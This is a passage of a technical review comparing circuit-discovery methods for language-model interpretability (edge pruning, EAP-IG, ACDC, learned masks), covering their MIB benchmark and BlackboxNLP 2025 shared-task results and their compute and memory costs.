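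A CPR of 5.6 is strange for a circuit meant to explain the model, though, since a perfect match gives 1. If the empty circuit's logit difference is the full model's with the sign reversed, an f of 5.6 means the circuit's logit difference is about ten times the full model's. The same circuits would also have a CMD of at least 4.6, because the distance between the curve and 1 can't be smaller than the amount by which the curve exceeds 1. A random ranking has a CMD of about 0.7.

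MAttr's training objective explains its score. Arora and colleagues trained it to maximise the logit difference, averaged over uniformly drawn budgets. CPR is also the logit difference, rescaled and averaged uniformly over circuit sizes, so apart from blending activations during training, MAttr optimises the benchmark's score directly. UGS has a CPR near 1 because its loss penalises any departure from the model, while MAttr reaches 5.6 because its loss rewards a larger logit difference without limit. Much of the gap between the two masks therefore reflects their different objectives, and little of it can be credited to better search. The result is still informative, because CPR is meant to reward finding the components that help with a task, and MAttr does this better than any other entry.

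Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others, and because large circuits dominate the area under the curve. They propose a second score, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit still gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the components therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%, and the score cannot exceed 1.

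MAttr's lead largely disappears on this score. It is ahead of integrated gradients for some types of component and close behind for others. If training samples small budgets more often, MAttr beats integrated gradients on compactness but has a lower CPR.

The paper also tests two older kinds of mask: a simple sigmoid mask with a sparsity penalty, and node pruning, which applies the hard-concrete masks of edge pruning to nodes. When trained at one fixed sparsity to maximise the logit difference, both had a high CPR but were less compact than plain attribution with a single gradient. Training a separate mask for each of the benchmark's sizes improved both scores, but this took about 50 times as much computation as MAttr and still scored lower.

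In these separate runs, most components kept at a high sparsity were also kept at a lower one. This somewhat supports ranking edges by a single trained mask, as MIB does with UGS, because it suggests that the best small circuit is usually part of the best larger one. However, the evidence comes from two other mask methods, and from training that rewards a large logit difference instead of a close match.

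## The 2025 shared task: combining attribution with masks

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran an open competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in its circuit track. Only one team, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), trained masks. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, they used attribution scores as the starting point for edge pruning. Nikankin and colleagues tried to pick better edges from attribution scores without any training. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

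### How the organisers scored the entries

The organisers scored every entry on the private test set, using counterfactual ablation and nine circuit sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. A team could upload either nine separate circuits or one score per edge, from which the server built all nine. Uploading separate circuits would have suited learned masks, since a team could have trained one mask for each size, but Mondorf and colleagues trained one mask per task and model and turned it into a ranking of the edges.

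In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers conclude that all submissions performed about as well as the strongest baselines or better. They single out Nikankin and colleagues' method for CMD and a hybrid method by Mondorf and colleagues for CPR. They recommend further work on ensembles, which combine several methods, and on filtering out edges with unstable effects.

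That verdict looks generous, because the organisers label their tables as private-set results but the baseline rows repeat MIB's public-set scores. Mondorf and colleagues give private-set scores for EAP-IG on inputs, which are better (lower) on CMD. The table below uses these private-set scores as the baseline.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen |
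|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Warm-started edge pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

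No entry beats EAP-IG's CMD on IOI, and only the hybrid beats it on multiple choice, by 0.01 on 50 prompts. Path scoring did well on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5 it was not far from a random ranking. (The organisers list its 0.54 under arithmetic, but it almost certainly belongs to multiple choice, where they list its CPR.)

In the baseline row, EAP-IG scores 1.15 on multiple choice, close to its public score of 1.16. So neither the apparent misprint of 1.61 in MIB's private CPR table nor the 0.95 that a shifted column would imply seems right. UGS, with 1.17, is then about level with EAP-IG.

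### Averaging attribution scores

The parallel ensemble combines the scores that EAP and the two variants of EAP-IG give each edge into a single score. All three methods estimate the effect of ablating that edge alone, so Mondorf and colleagues treat the scores as comparable and do not rescale them. They tried the mean, a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum. Taking the maximum is like keeping every edge that at least one method selects, while taking the minimum is like keeping only those that all three select. The plain mean worked best. They also tried adding information flow routes but left it out because its results were clearly weaker.

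Averaging can help because the three methods make different errors, which can cancel when they are in opposite directions. In the earlier example of a saturating metric, the true effect was −1. EAP gave 0, EAP-IG on inputs gave −2 and EAP-IG on activations gave −1. Their mean is −1, though it was lucky that the errors cancelled exactly.

Something like this seems to happen on IOI. On the public test set, the average has a CPR of 2.06 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the best of the three methods. On Qwen-2.5, it has a CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.63, even though EAP does no better than random there. On multiple choice, however, EAP and EAP-IG on activations are both much weaker than EAP-IG on inputs, and averaging all three lowered CPR to 0.99 on the public set and 0.79 on the private one. Averaged over the three combinations on the private set, the parallel ensemble's CPR is 1.59,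 the same as EAP-IG alone.

### Starting edge pruning from attribution scores

Edge pruning normally starts with nearly all edges in place and removes them gradually. The sequential ensemble starts with most of them already close to removed:

1. Compute EAP-IG scores on inputs and take their absolute values.
2. Rank the edges within each layer and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1.
3. Turn each rank into a probability of keeping the edge, so that the average matches a chosen starting sparsity. A starting sparsity of 95% means an average probability of 5%.
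4. Convert each probability into log α, the parameter that edge pruning trains.
5. Train for 1,000 steps, a third as many as Bhaskar and colleagues used on IOI.
6. Give each edge a sign, because trained masks are never negative and the ranking for CPR needs to know which edges are harmful.

Ranking edges within layers discards much of the information in their EAP-IG scores. The top-ranked edge in a layer gets a high starting probability even if every edge in that layer has a tiny effect, and training then has to determine which layers matter.

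Mondorf and colleagues used two ways to get the signs. One reuses the signs of the original EAP-IG scores. The other recomputes them by running the model with the trained masks in place and taking the gradient of a metric with respect to each mask, which indicates whether keeping more of that edge would help. They chose between the two with a search over settings, which led them to use the recomputed signs for GPT-2 small and EAP-IG's signs for both tasks on Qwen-2.5.

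The hybrid ensemble averages the three attribution scores with the signed scores from warm-started edge pruning. This is somewhat crude, because attribution scores are in units of the metric, whereas mask values run from 0 to 1. Restoring the sign does not put the two on the same scale, and Mondorf and colleagues do not describe any rescaling that would.

They ran all of this on the three combinations that the shared task required: IOI on GPT-2 small, and IOI and multiple choice on the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. There are no edge pruning scores for Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1. The method can run on models that large, since Bhaskar and colleagues had used it on CodeLlama-13B, which is larger than either. But the shared task provides evidence about masks only for two small models.

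A more serious omission is that Mondorf and colleagues report no scores for edge pruning from its usual initialization. Their tables show the effect of adding mask training to EAP-IG, but without that baseline, readers can't tell how starting from EAP-IG changes the results of mask training.

### Where warm-started masks helped

Warm-started edge pruning raised the average CPR on the private set from 1.59 to 1.75. Nearly all of the increase came from IOI on GPT-2 small, where CPR rose by 0.48. On Qwen-2.5, CPR fell by 0.02 on IOI and rose by 0.01 on multiple choice. The gain on GPT-2 small is probably real, because CPR also rose on the public set, by 0.37.

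On the private set, edge pruning's CMD was slightly worse than EAP-IG's in all three cases, even though edge pruning trains its masks to match the full model and CMD is supposed to measure that match. Part of the reason may be that IOI left little room for improvement. The training target also suits CMD poorly, since Mondorf and colleagues trained towards circuits with at most 2.5% of the edges, while CMD depends mostly on much larger circuits.

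The hybrid had the best CPR on all three combinations, tied with the parallel ensemble on one. Comparing it with the parallel ensemble shows what the mask contributes to the average:

| Combination | Parallel ensemble, private (public) | Hybrid, private (public) | Difference in CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.11 (2.06) | 2.43 (2.23) | 0.32 (0.17) |
| IOI, Qwen | 1.88 (1.83) | 1.88 (1.83) | 0 (0) |
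| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.79 (0.99) | 1.19 (1.22) | 0.40 (0.23) |

On IOI in Qwen-2.5, the masks did not visibly improve either score on either test set. On multiple choice they helped a lot, but mainly by making up for the loss from averaging in two weak methods. The hybrid scored only 0.04 above EAP-IG alone on the private multiple-choice set. That difference is well within the noise for test sets of 50 prompts each, since warm-started edge pruning scored 1.16 on one set and 0.99 on the other.

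Tuning may account for some of the gains. Mondorf and colleagues searched over ten settings, with 17,496 possible combinations, and chose the combination with the lowest CMD minus CPR on the validation prompts. CPR varies by tenths and CMD by hundredths, so in effect they chose the settings with the highest CPR. This is legitimate in a competition, and the test prompts were separate, but nobody tuned EAP-IG in the same way.

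### Better selection without masks

Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they built circuits from them. They started from the observation that an edge's score can change sign between samples of the training data. Over ten samples, the sign changed for 9.1% of edges for IOI on GPT-2 small and 6.5% for multiple choice on Qwen-2.5, excluding edges with an average score of practically zero.

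Their first change uses bootstrapping to remove such edges. They draw ten new datasets from the original by sampling prompts with replacement, compute EAP-IG on each, and form an interval around the edge's mean score μ:

μ ± 1.96 × σ/√10,

where σ is the standard deviation over the ten runs. An edge stays only if the whole interval lies on the correct side of a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0, μ is 0.02 and σ is also 0.02. The interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.032, so the edge stays.

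This filter is more lenient than a 95% interval should be. The spread of bootstrap means already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. Without the division, the interval would run from −0.019 to 0.059 and the filter would remove the edge. The filter may still work well in practice, but it removes only the most unstable edges.

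The second change applies to CMD, where MIB ranks edges by absolute score. Nikankin and colleagues argue that this includes too many harmful edges. They therefore reserve a share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute score. For a 100-edge circuit and a ratio of 0.6, they first add the 60 edges with the highest positive scores.

The third change replaces the greedy procedure, which builds a connected circuit backwards from the output, with integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising many yes-or-no choices at once. It finds the set of edges with the highest total score that stays within the size limit and has no dead ends.

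They used the programming step with the ratio for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. The results below are for the public test set.

| Score and selection | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Gemma | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Gemma | ARC easy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, greedy | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.046 |
| CMD, programming and ratio | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
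| CPR, greedy | 2.49 | 2.27 | 5.62 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| CPR, programming and bootstrapping | 2.51 | 2.51 | 5.45 | 1.09 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each combination improved the scores in four of the six columns, mostly by very little. The only sizeable gain was 0.24 in CPR for IOI on Qwen-2.5, and CPR for IOI on Gemma-2 fell by 0.16.

Their CPR values can't be compared directly with Mondorf and colleagues'. The greedy baseline alone scores 2.49 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG in MIB's table. On the private leaderboard, their entry scored 1.89, the same as plain EAP-IG, so improved selection shows no CPR gain over EAP-IG on the three combinations that both teams entered. The hybrid's average gain on those combinations is 0.24.

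Improved selection has leaderboard results for more models, covering nine of the eleven model-task combinations. Four of these pair Llama-3.1 or Gemma-2 with tasks other than IOI. The results are also uneven. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, the entry's CMD is 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG on the public set.

The ablations on the validation prompts are more informative than the totals. Bootstrapping alone raised CPR on all six combinations, by between 0.01 and 0.36, but it worsened CMD on four of them. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Perhaps bootstrapping removes edges that have small, unstable effects individually but that large circuits need to match the model. Once the programming step was in use, the reserved share of positive edges did not change the scores on GPT-2 small or Qwen-2.5.

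The programming step found circuits with a significantly higher total score, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that EAP-IG's scores differ from the edges' true importance. If so, selecting edges better can improve faithfulness only to a limited extent, and the scores need to improve. This is a reason to try mask training, which re-estimates each edge's importance as the rest of the circuit changes.

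### Joint training, a better start or less noise

The gain on GPT-2 small could come from training the masks jointly, from starting that training with a good initialization, or from errors in the attribution scores cancelling out. The CPR of 2.37 is weaker evidence for joint training than it appears, because much of it must come from the signs that Mondorf and colleagues add after training. Edge pruning, like UGS, trains its masks to match the model, which should keep CPR near 1. To reach 2.37, a ranking has to put harmful edges last, and the trained masks don't show which edges are harmful.

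The three runs fit this reading. CPR stayed at EAP-IG's level when the signs came from EAP-IG, and rose only on GPT-2 small, where the signs were recomputed in the masked model. This evidence is only suggestive because the runs also differ in model, task and settings. Joint training could still have helped indirectly, by providing a better circuit in which to compute the signs.

Exact edge patching gives another reason for doubt, because it involves no joint training yet has a CPR of 2.30 on GPT-2 small in MIB's public results. On the same test set, warm-started edge pruning scores 2.22 and the hybrid scores 2.23. Correcting EAP-IG's errors about individual edges would therefore be enough to explain the whole gain.

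A separate experiment by Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, comes closest to testing the better start. They ran edge pruning on IOI in GPT-2 small, once from its usual starting values and once from values based on EAP. Both runs had 200 training prompts and a sparsity of about 94%.

| Method | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy |
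|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | not reported | 3.13 | 0.698 |
| Edge pruning, usual start | 0.190 | 3.48 | 0.772 |
| Edge pruning, EAP start | 0.188 | 3.42 | 0.759 |

The two versions of edge pruning found almost equally good circuits, but the one with the EAP start finished in about half the time. Gu and colleagues also report that this version kept the S-inhibition heads, which EAP alone drops at high sparsity because their individual scores are low. Their case study compares it with EAP, so edge pruning may keep these heads even without the EAP start. On this evidence, a better start makes training faster but doesn't lead to a better circuit. However, they tested one task at one sparsity and used plain EAP for the start. The start could matter more with only 1,000 training steps, as in the shared task.

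Noise plausibly contributes, since attribution scores vary widely between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small is often about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it is often larger than the mean. When they resampled the prompts and reran EAP-IG, two circuits shared on average 56% of the edges found in either, across three models and three tasks.

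Averaging over enough prompts removes most of this variation. When the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error of the average is about 10% of the mean with 110 prompts and 1% with 10,000. These are the sizes of MIB's training sets for multiple choice and IOI, so if each team used the full sets, sampling noise should matter on multiple choice and very little on IOI. Yet the parallel ensemble helped on IOI and did harm on multiple choice, so its benefit probably comes more from cancelling systematic errors, such as those caused by saturation, than from averaging out random ones.

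Averaging several methods also reduces random error less when their errors are correlated. If three scores have independent errors of equal size, their mean has an error 42% smaller. But the three attribution methods use the same prompts and the same differences between activations, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 7%.

Four additional runs on the shared task's three combinations would separate these explanations:

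| Run | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG's starting masks without training, with recomputed signs | the effect of the signs |
| Edge pruning from its usual start, with the same steps, tuning and sign recovery | the effect of the attribution start |
| Edge pruning from EAP-IG scores shuffled among the edges | whether a sparse start helps regardless of which edges it favours |
| The average of several EAP-IG runs on resampled prompts | the effect of random noise |

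Edge pruning from its usual start is the most important of these runs. If it matched the warm-started version on GPT-2 small, attribution would have contributed only speed, but if it scored clearly lower, the warm start would explain the difference. The run without training is nearly as important, because if it also reached a CPR of about 2.3, mask training would have contributed nothing to the main gain. Each run would need several random seeds, because edge pruning's choice of edges on GPT-2 small varies considerably between seeds, and Mondorf and colleagues report only one score for each method.

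## What each method costs in time and memory

The time and memory a search needs depend mainly on how many times it runs the model and how many activations it stores. On GPT-2 small, one run of edge pruning takes less than an hour on a single GPU, so repeating it with several seeds is practical. On a model with 13 billion parameters, one run took more than a thousand GPU-hours.

### Counting the edges

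GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, the number that Li and Janson give. A head can receive input from the embedding and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in each earlier layer. Over the 12 layers, the numbers of possible senders add up to 870. Each layer has 36 head inputs (a query, key and value for each of 12 heads), so 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges lead into heads. MLPs also read from the heads in their own layer and receive 1,014 edges. The final output receives the remaining 157.

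Edges into heads dominate this sum. In a model with L layers of H heads, the total is roughly

edges ≈ 1.5 × (L × H)².

Doubling the number of heads therefore gives a model about four times as many edges. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 40 layers of 40 heads, so the formula gives 3.84 million edges, close to the 3,872,820 that Bhaskar and colleagues count.

### Counting the passes

A forward pass computes the model's output for a prompt, and a backward pass computes gradients. Exact patching needs one forward pass for each edge on each prompt pair. ACDC needs at most that many, since it can skip the incoming edges of a node that has already lost all its outgoing ones. *MechRL* (2026), which describes a pruning policy trained by reinforcement learning, reports that ACDC took between several thousand and nearly 20,000 forward passes for each behaviour.

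EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges there are. EAP-IG needs a forward and a backward pass for each of its steps. Its activation variant repeats these steps for every layer, because it changes one layer's outputs while the earlier layers process the original prompt. In GPT-2 small, this takes 12 series of passes if all the senders in a layer change together, or 157 if each sender changes separately.

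For learned masks, the number of passes depends on the length of training. Edge pruning takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompt pairs each, so it processes 96,000 pairs. Each pair needs up to three forward passes (one through the full model, one on the counterfactual prompt and one through the masked model) and one backward pass.

| Method | Passes per prompt pair | GPT-2 small, 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
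| Exact patching | 32,491 | 6.5 million |
| ACDC | up to 32,491 | up to 6.5 million |
| EAP | 3 | 600 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, 5 steps | 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 | 2,400 |
| EAP-IG on activations, 5 steps | 2 + 2 × 5 × 12 = 122 | 24,400 |
| Edge pruning | 4 × 480 = 1,920 | 384,000 |

By this count, edge pruning needs 640 times as many passes as EAP but only about a seventeenth of ACDC's maximum. Its advantage over ACDC should grow with model size, since its number of training steps doesn't have to increase with the number of edges. However, 3,000 steps may not be enough to train millions of masks.

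### Why edge masks need so much memory

With a mask on every edge, the model has to keep all earlier outputs separate. Edge pruning does this by adding each new output to a growing list.

If every attention layer, every MLP and the final output keeps its own copy of the list for the backward pass, the copies contain 2,041 vectors per token (870 for the attention layers, 1,014 for the MLPs and 157 for the output). Each vector has 768 numbers of 4 bytes. With 64 tokens per prompt, 32 prompts per batch, and both original and counterfactual values to store, the lists take roughly 26 GB. *PAHQ* reports that edge pruning used 33 GB on GPT-2 small, so such copies could account for most of it. Ordinary ACDC used 6.23 GB.

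Node masks avoid this problem because all receivers get the same blended output from a sender, so a single running sum is enough. Haider and colleagues consider edge ablation intractable for large models and mask only nodes.

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues could not fit UGS on an 80 GB GPU for Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1, even with a batch size of 1. The estimate above suggests why even one prompt may not fit. Llama-3.1 has 32 layers of 32 heads, and its vectors have 4,096 numbers. If UGS stored activations in the same way, they would take about 1.1 GB per token. A 40-token prompt would need 46 GB, plus 32 GB for the model's weights at 32-bit precision, for a total of 78 GB before counting anything else.

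Mueller and colleagues also left out methods that would have taken more than a week. Exact edge patching on Llama-3.1 would have to test about 1.6 million edges, each on the whole set of prompts. Finishing in a week would require testing 2.6 edges per second.

### Measured times on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on IOI, using one H100 GPU and circuits of about 96.6% sparsity.

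| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s (5.2 hours) | 40,759 s (11.3 hours) | not run |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s (3.4 hours) |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 s (46 minutes) | 2,931 s (49 minutes) | 3,042 s (51 minutes) |

ACDC's running time roughly doubled when the number of examples doubled. At that rate, it would need nearly four months to process 100,000 examples. Based on these timings, it would be faster than edge pruning only with fewer than about 30 examples.

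EAP is faster than edge pruning with few examples but slower with many. EAP was 131 times as fast with 200 examples and 68 times as fast with 400, but edge pruning was four times as fast with 100,000. The two would take equally long at roughly 25,000 examples.

This reversal depends on edge pruning's fixed number of steps. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that its running time would grow in proportion to the number of passes through the dataset. They argue that the comparison at 100,000 examples is still fair because each method processes almost every example once.

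The comparison is also unfair to EAP because its run probably used smaller batches or less efficient code. EAP took about 0.12 seconds per example and edge pruning about 0.03, although edge pruning does at least as much computation on each one. Start-up time can't explain the difference, since EAP's time doubled when the number of examples did. At edge pruning's speed per example, EAP would have finished the large dataset in about 53 minutes, nearly the same time as edge pruning. There is also little reason to run EAP on 100,000 examples, since its circuits were no better than with 200.

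*PAHQ* timed edge pruning again on an H20 GPU and varied the number of training steps. The ranges below cover datasets of 200, 400 and 100,000 examples.

| Training steps | Time | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 29–35 minutes | 3.56–4.17 |
| 800 | 52–63 minutes | 1.72–2.41 |
| 1,600 | 98–133 minutes | 0.39–0.48 |
| 3,000 | 199–212 minutes | 0.19–0.27 |

Cutting edge pruning's training short saves time but makes the circuit much worse. On the same GPU, an accelerated version of ACDC reached a divergence of 0.83 in 22 minutes, and edge pruning needed between one and two hours to do better. The accelerated ACDC is therefore the better choice for half an hour of computing time, but edge pruning is better when an afternoon is available. A divergence of 0.83 is three to four times as high as edge pruning's result after full training, although *PAHQ* calls the increase in divergence modest.

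The two studies disagree on whether edge pruning is faster than ordinary ACDC. Edge pruning took about a seventh of ACDC's time in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment and twice ACDC's time in the later one, where ACDC needed 99 minutes. The difference in GPUs can't fully explain the disagreement, because edge pruning was four times slower on the H20 while ACDC was three times faster. The ACDC runs may have used different numbers of prompts, which would affect ACDC's time much more than edge pruning's.

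On very small models, masks can need the most compute. Gupta and colleagues ran SP on InterpBench for 3,000 epochs (full passes through the data) at each penalty they tried, and Gupta later described it as the most compute-intensive of the five methods. A model with six layers of four heads, the size of InterpBench's IOI model, has only about 1,100 edges, so ACDC can test each edge once in fewer passes through the data than a single SP run takes.

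### Edge pruning on CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues showed that edge masks can be learned for large models even when this takes more memory than a single GPU has. They ran edge pruning on CodeLlama-13B by dividing the model across 32 H100 GPUs. To save memory, they also used 16-bit precision and gradient checkpointing, which recomputes activations during the backward pass instead of storing them all. Each run also needed 600 GB of RAM.

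The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One circuit search used prompts that gave an instruction, and another used prompts with three worked examples. Each search ran for 6,000 steps with one example per step and took around 35 hours.

| | Instruction | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the circuit | 1,041 | 1,464 |
| Sparsity | 99.97% | 99.96% |
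| Full model's accuracy | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit's accuracy | 79.25% | 87.25% |
| Same answer as the full model | 90.00% | 91.25% |

The circuits are tiny compared with the model and nearly as accurate. They give a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten, but their accuracy drops by less than that because some of the different answers are correct.

The two circuits share 653 edges, or 62.7% of the smaller circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses much the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. That seems reasonable, but the instruction circuit's accuracy on prompts with worked examples was 74.50%, well below the full model's. On GPT-2 small, changing the seed alone can change a good part of a circuit, so runs with different seeds would show how much of the mismatch comes from chance.

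Repeating the searches would take a lot of compute, though. Each search used 32 GPUs for 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, about 1,500 times as much as a typical 45-minute run on GPT-2 small. The two searches together account for almost half of the 5,000 GPU-hours that Bhaskar and colleagues estimate for their whole project.

ACDC would take far longer on CodeLlama-13B, which has 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 small and 111 times as many parameters. If the time per pass grows with the number of parameters, a search that takes 5.2 hours on GPT-2 small would take nearly eight years. Larger models often use a GPU more efficiently, so this estimate is probably too high, but even a tenth of that time would be impractical. By the same reasoning, EAP's 21 seconds would become about 40 minutes, if enough memory were available. Bhaskar and colleagues report no attribution results on this model, so it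 isn't clear how much the additional GPU-hours improved the circuit.

### The cost of repeated runs

Timing tables usually give the time to find one circuit, but a benchmark such as MIB requires circuits of many sizes. Training edge pruning separately for each of nine sizes on GPT-2 small would take about seven hours at 46 minutes per run, or about 21 hours with three seeds per size. EAP would still take 21 seconds, because a single ranking covers every size. On CodeLlama-13B, nine edge pruning runs would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, twice the compute used for the entire edge pruning project.

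ACDC has the same problem, because each new threshold requires a new search. *PAHQ* used 21 thresholds to draw its curves. If each search took 99 minutes, one curve would take about 35 hours. The actual time should be shorter, since higher thresholds remove more edges early and leave fewer to test.

Learned masks must be trained again for each penalty or seed tried. UGS, for example, was run with six penalties in MIB. Bhaskar and colleagues tested edge pruning with 12 seeds on each of three tasks, which took 36 runs, or about 27 GPU-hours. Attribution has no random starting point, but one may want to repeat it on resampled prompts. Ten runs of EAP on 200 examples would take three and a half minutes.

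Users can avoid some of the retraining by choosing the circuit's size after training. Edge pruning's code searches for the cut-off, usually between 0.2 and 0.8, that gives the circuit the desired number of edges. A user can choose another cut-off to get a different size without more training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does something similar with node masks in models whose weights are mostly zero. After training, it uses binary search to find the circuit size that reaches a target loss.

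This shortcut is safest for small changes in size, because the masks were trained for a different size. When a benchmark needs the full range of sizes, MAttr is a better choice and uses about a fiftieth of the compute needed to train a separate mask for each size.

### Cheaper ACDC and cheaper masks

*PAHQ* speeds up ACDC by using 8 bits for attention heads and 16 bits for other components, except for the head where the tested edge starts, which stays at 32 bits. This works because ACDC tests one edge at a time, so it is always clear which activations need to be precise.

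| Version of ACDC | Time on GPT-2 small | Memory | AUROC on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 99 min 18 s | 6.23 GB | 0.98 |
| 8 bits throughout | 27 min 47 s | 4.15 GB | 0.53 |
| Mixed precision | 20 min 36 s | 4.24 GB | 0.96 |

Mixed precision cut ACDC's running time by 79% and its memory use by 32%, with little loss in AUROC. Using 8 bits everywhere saved about as much but ruined the result, because rounding erased the small effects that ACDC has to measure.

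Much of the mixed-precision search's speed comes from overlapping data transfers with computation. The program must copy high-precision weights from main memory to the GPU whenever the tested head changes. Without the overlap, the search took 94 minutes, hardly less than ordinary ACDC.

A fivefold speed-up doesn't change how running time grows with model size. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads, so the speed-up offsets only about a 2.2-fold increase in heads, even if each pass takes no longer. *PAHQ* includes results for larger versions of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL, but reports only their KL divergences, not their running times.

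Mask methods would benefit most from using less memory. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) presents a version of DiscoGP, a method that trains masks on weights and edges, that uses less GPU memory and leaves the circuits unchanged. Its memory use grows with the third power of the number of layers and heads instead of the fourth. Growth with the fourth power would be expected if memory grows with the number of edges, which is proportional to L² × H² for L layers and H heads per layer. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, removing one factor of 12 could reduce that part of the memory by up to 92%, though this figure is calculated from the growth rates, not measured.

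Starting edge pruning from EAP scores can also reduce training time. It roughly halved the running time in Gu and colleagues' experiment on IOI. *MechRL* trained one policy to prune circuits for all behaviours, to avoid starting again for each one. So far, the results don't favour this approach. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of ten behaviours, and EAP-IG needed far less compute.

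## Why the benchmarks rank the methods differently

In the papers that introduced them, edge pruning and UGS clearly beat ACDC and EAP. On InterpBench, however, edge SP did slightly worse than ACDC and EAP-IG, and on MIB, UGS did no better than EAP-IG. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most studies compared different sets of methods. The table lists the main comparisons, including one from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which introduced EAP-IG.

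| Study | Greedy search or exact patching | Learned masks | Gradient attribution | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | ACDC | node SP | HISP | overlap with hand-found and compiled circuits |
| Syed and colleagues | ACDC | none | EAP | overlap with hand-found circuits |
| Hanna and colleagues | exact patching | none | EAP, EAP-IG | faithfulness |
| Miller, Chughtai and Saunders | ACDC | node SP, edge SP | HISP | overlap with compiled circuits |
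| Gupta and colleagues | ACDC | node SP, edge SP | EAP, EAP-IG | overlap with trained-in circuits |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | ACDC | edge pruning | EAP | KL divergence |
| Li and Janson | ACDC | UGS, hard-concrete masks | EAP | KL divergence |
| Mueller and colleagues | exact patching | UGS | EAP, EAP-IG | CMD and CPR |
| Haider and colleagues | none | edge pruning | EAP | KL divergence, accuracy |
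| Gu and colleagues | none | edge pruning | EAP | KL divergence, accuracy |
| Mondorf and colleagues | none | edge pruning from an attribution start | EAP, EAP-IG | CMD and CPR |
| Geng and colleagues | ACDC | edge SP | EAP, EAP-IG | agreement with the full model |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | ACDC | none | EAP-IG | share of accuracy kept |

Of the four mask methods, only node SP and edge SP ever share a row, so each study's results for masks cover just one or two particular methods. Those results may carry over to the other mask methods, since all four lower a similar loss by gradient descent, but Li and Janson's experiment is a reason for caution. UGS found better circuits at every size than their hard-concrete masks, which also worked on edges and used the same loss.

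### Missing opponents

The edge pruning and UGS papers left out EAP-IG. How much this matters depends on how much better EAP-IG is than EAP. Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges, and found EAP-IG's circuits at least as faithful on every task. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG also did at least as well as EAP in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

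The gap depends on the task, though. EAP-IG led by about 0.1 on Greater-Than, but both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 on IOI. Adding EAP-IG to the original edge pruning comparison might therefore have changed little on IOI, the task with the most experiments. This is an inference, because Hanna and colleagues did not test learned masks.

Missing comparisons also explain an apparent conflict about greedy search. ACDC did very well on InterpBench, while exact edge patching had an AUROC of 0.28 on MIB's known-circuit model, below the random control. These are different methods, and no study in the table ran both. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on 16 models, while the 0.28 comes from only one.

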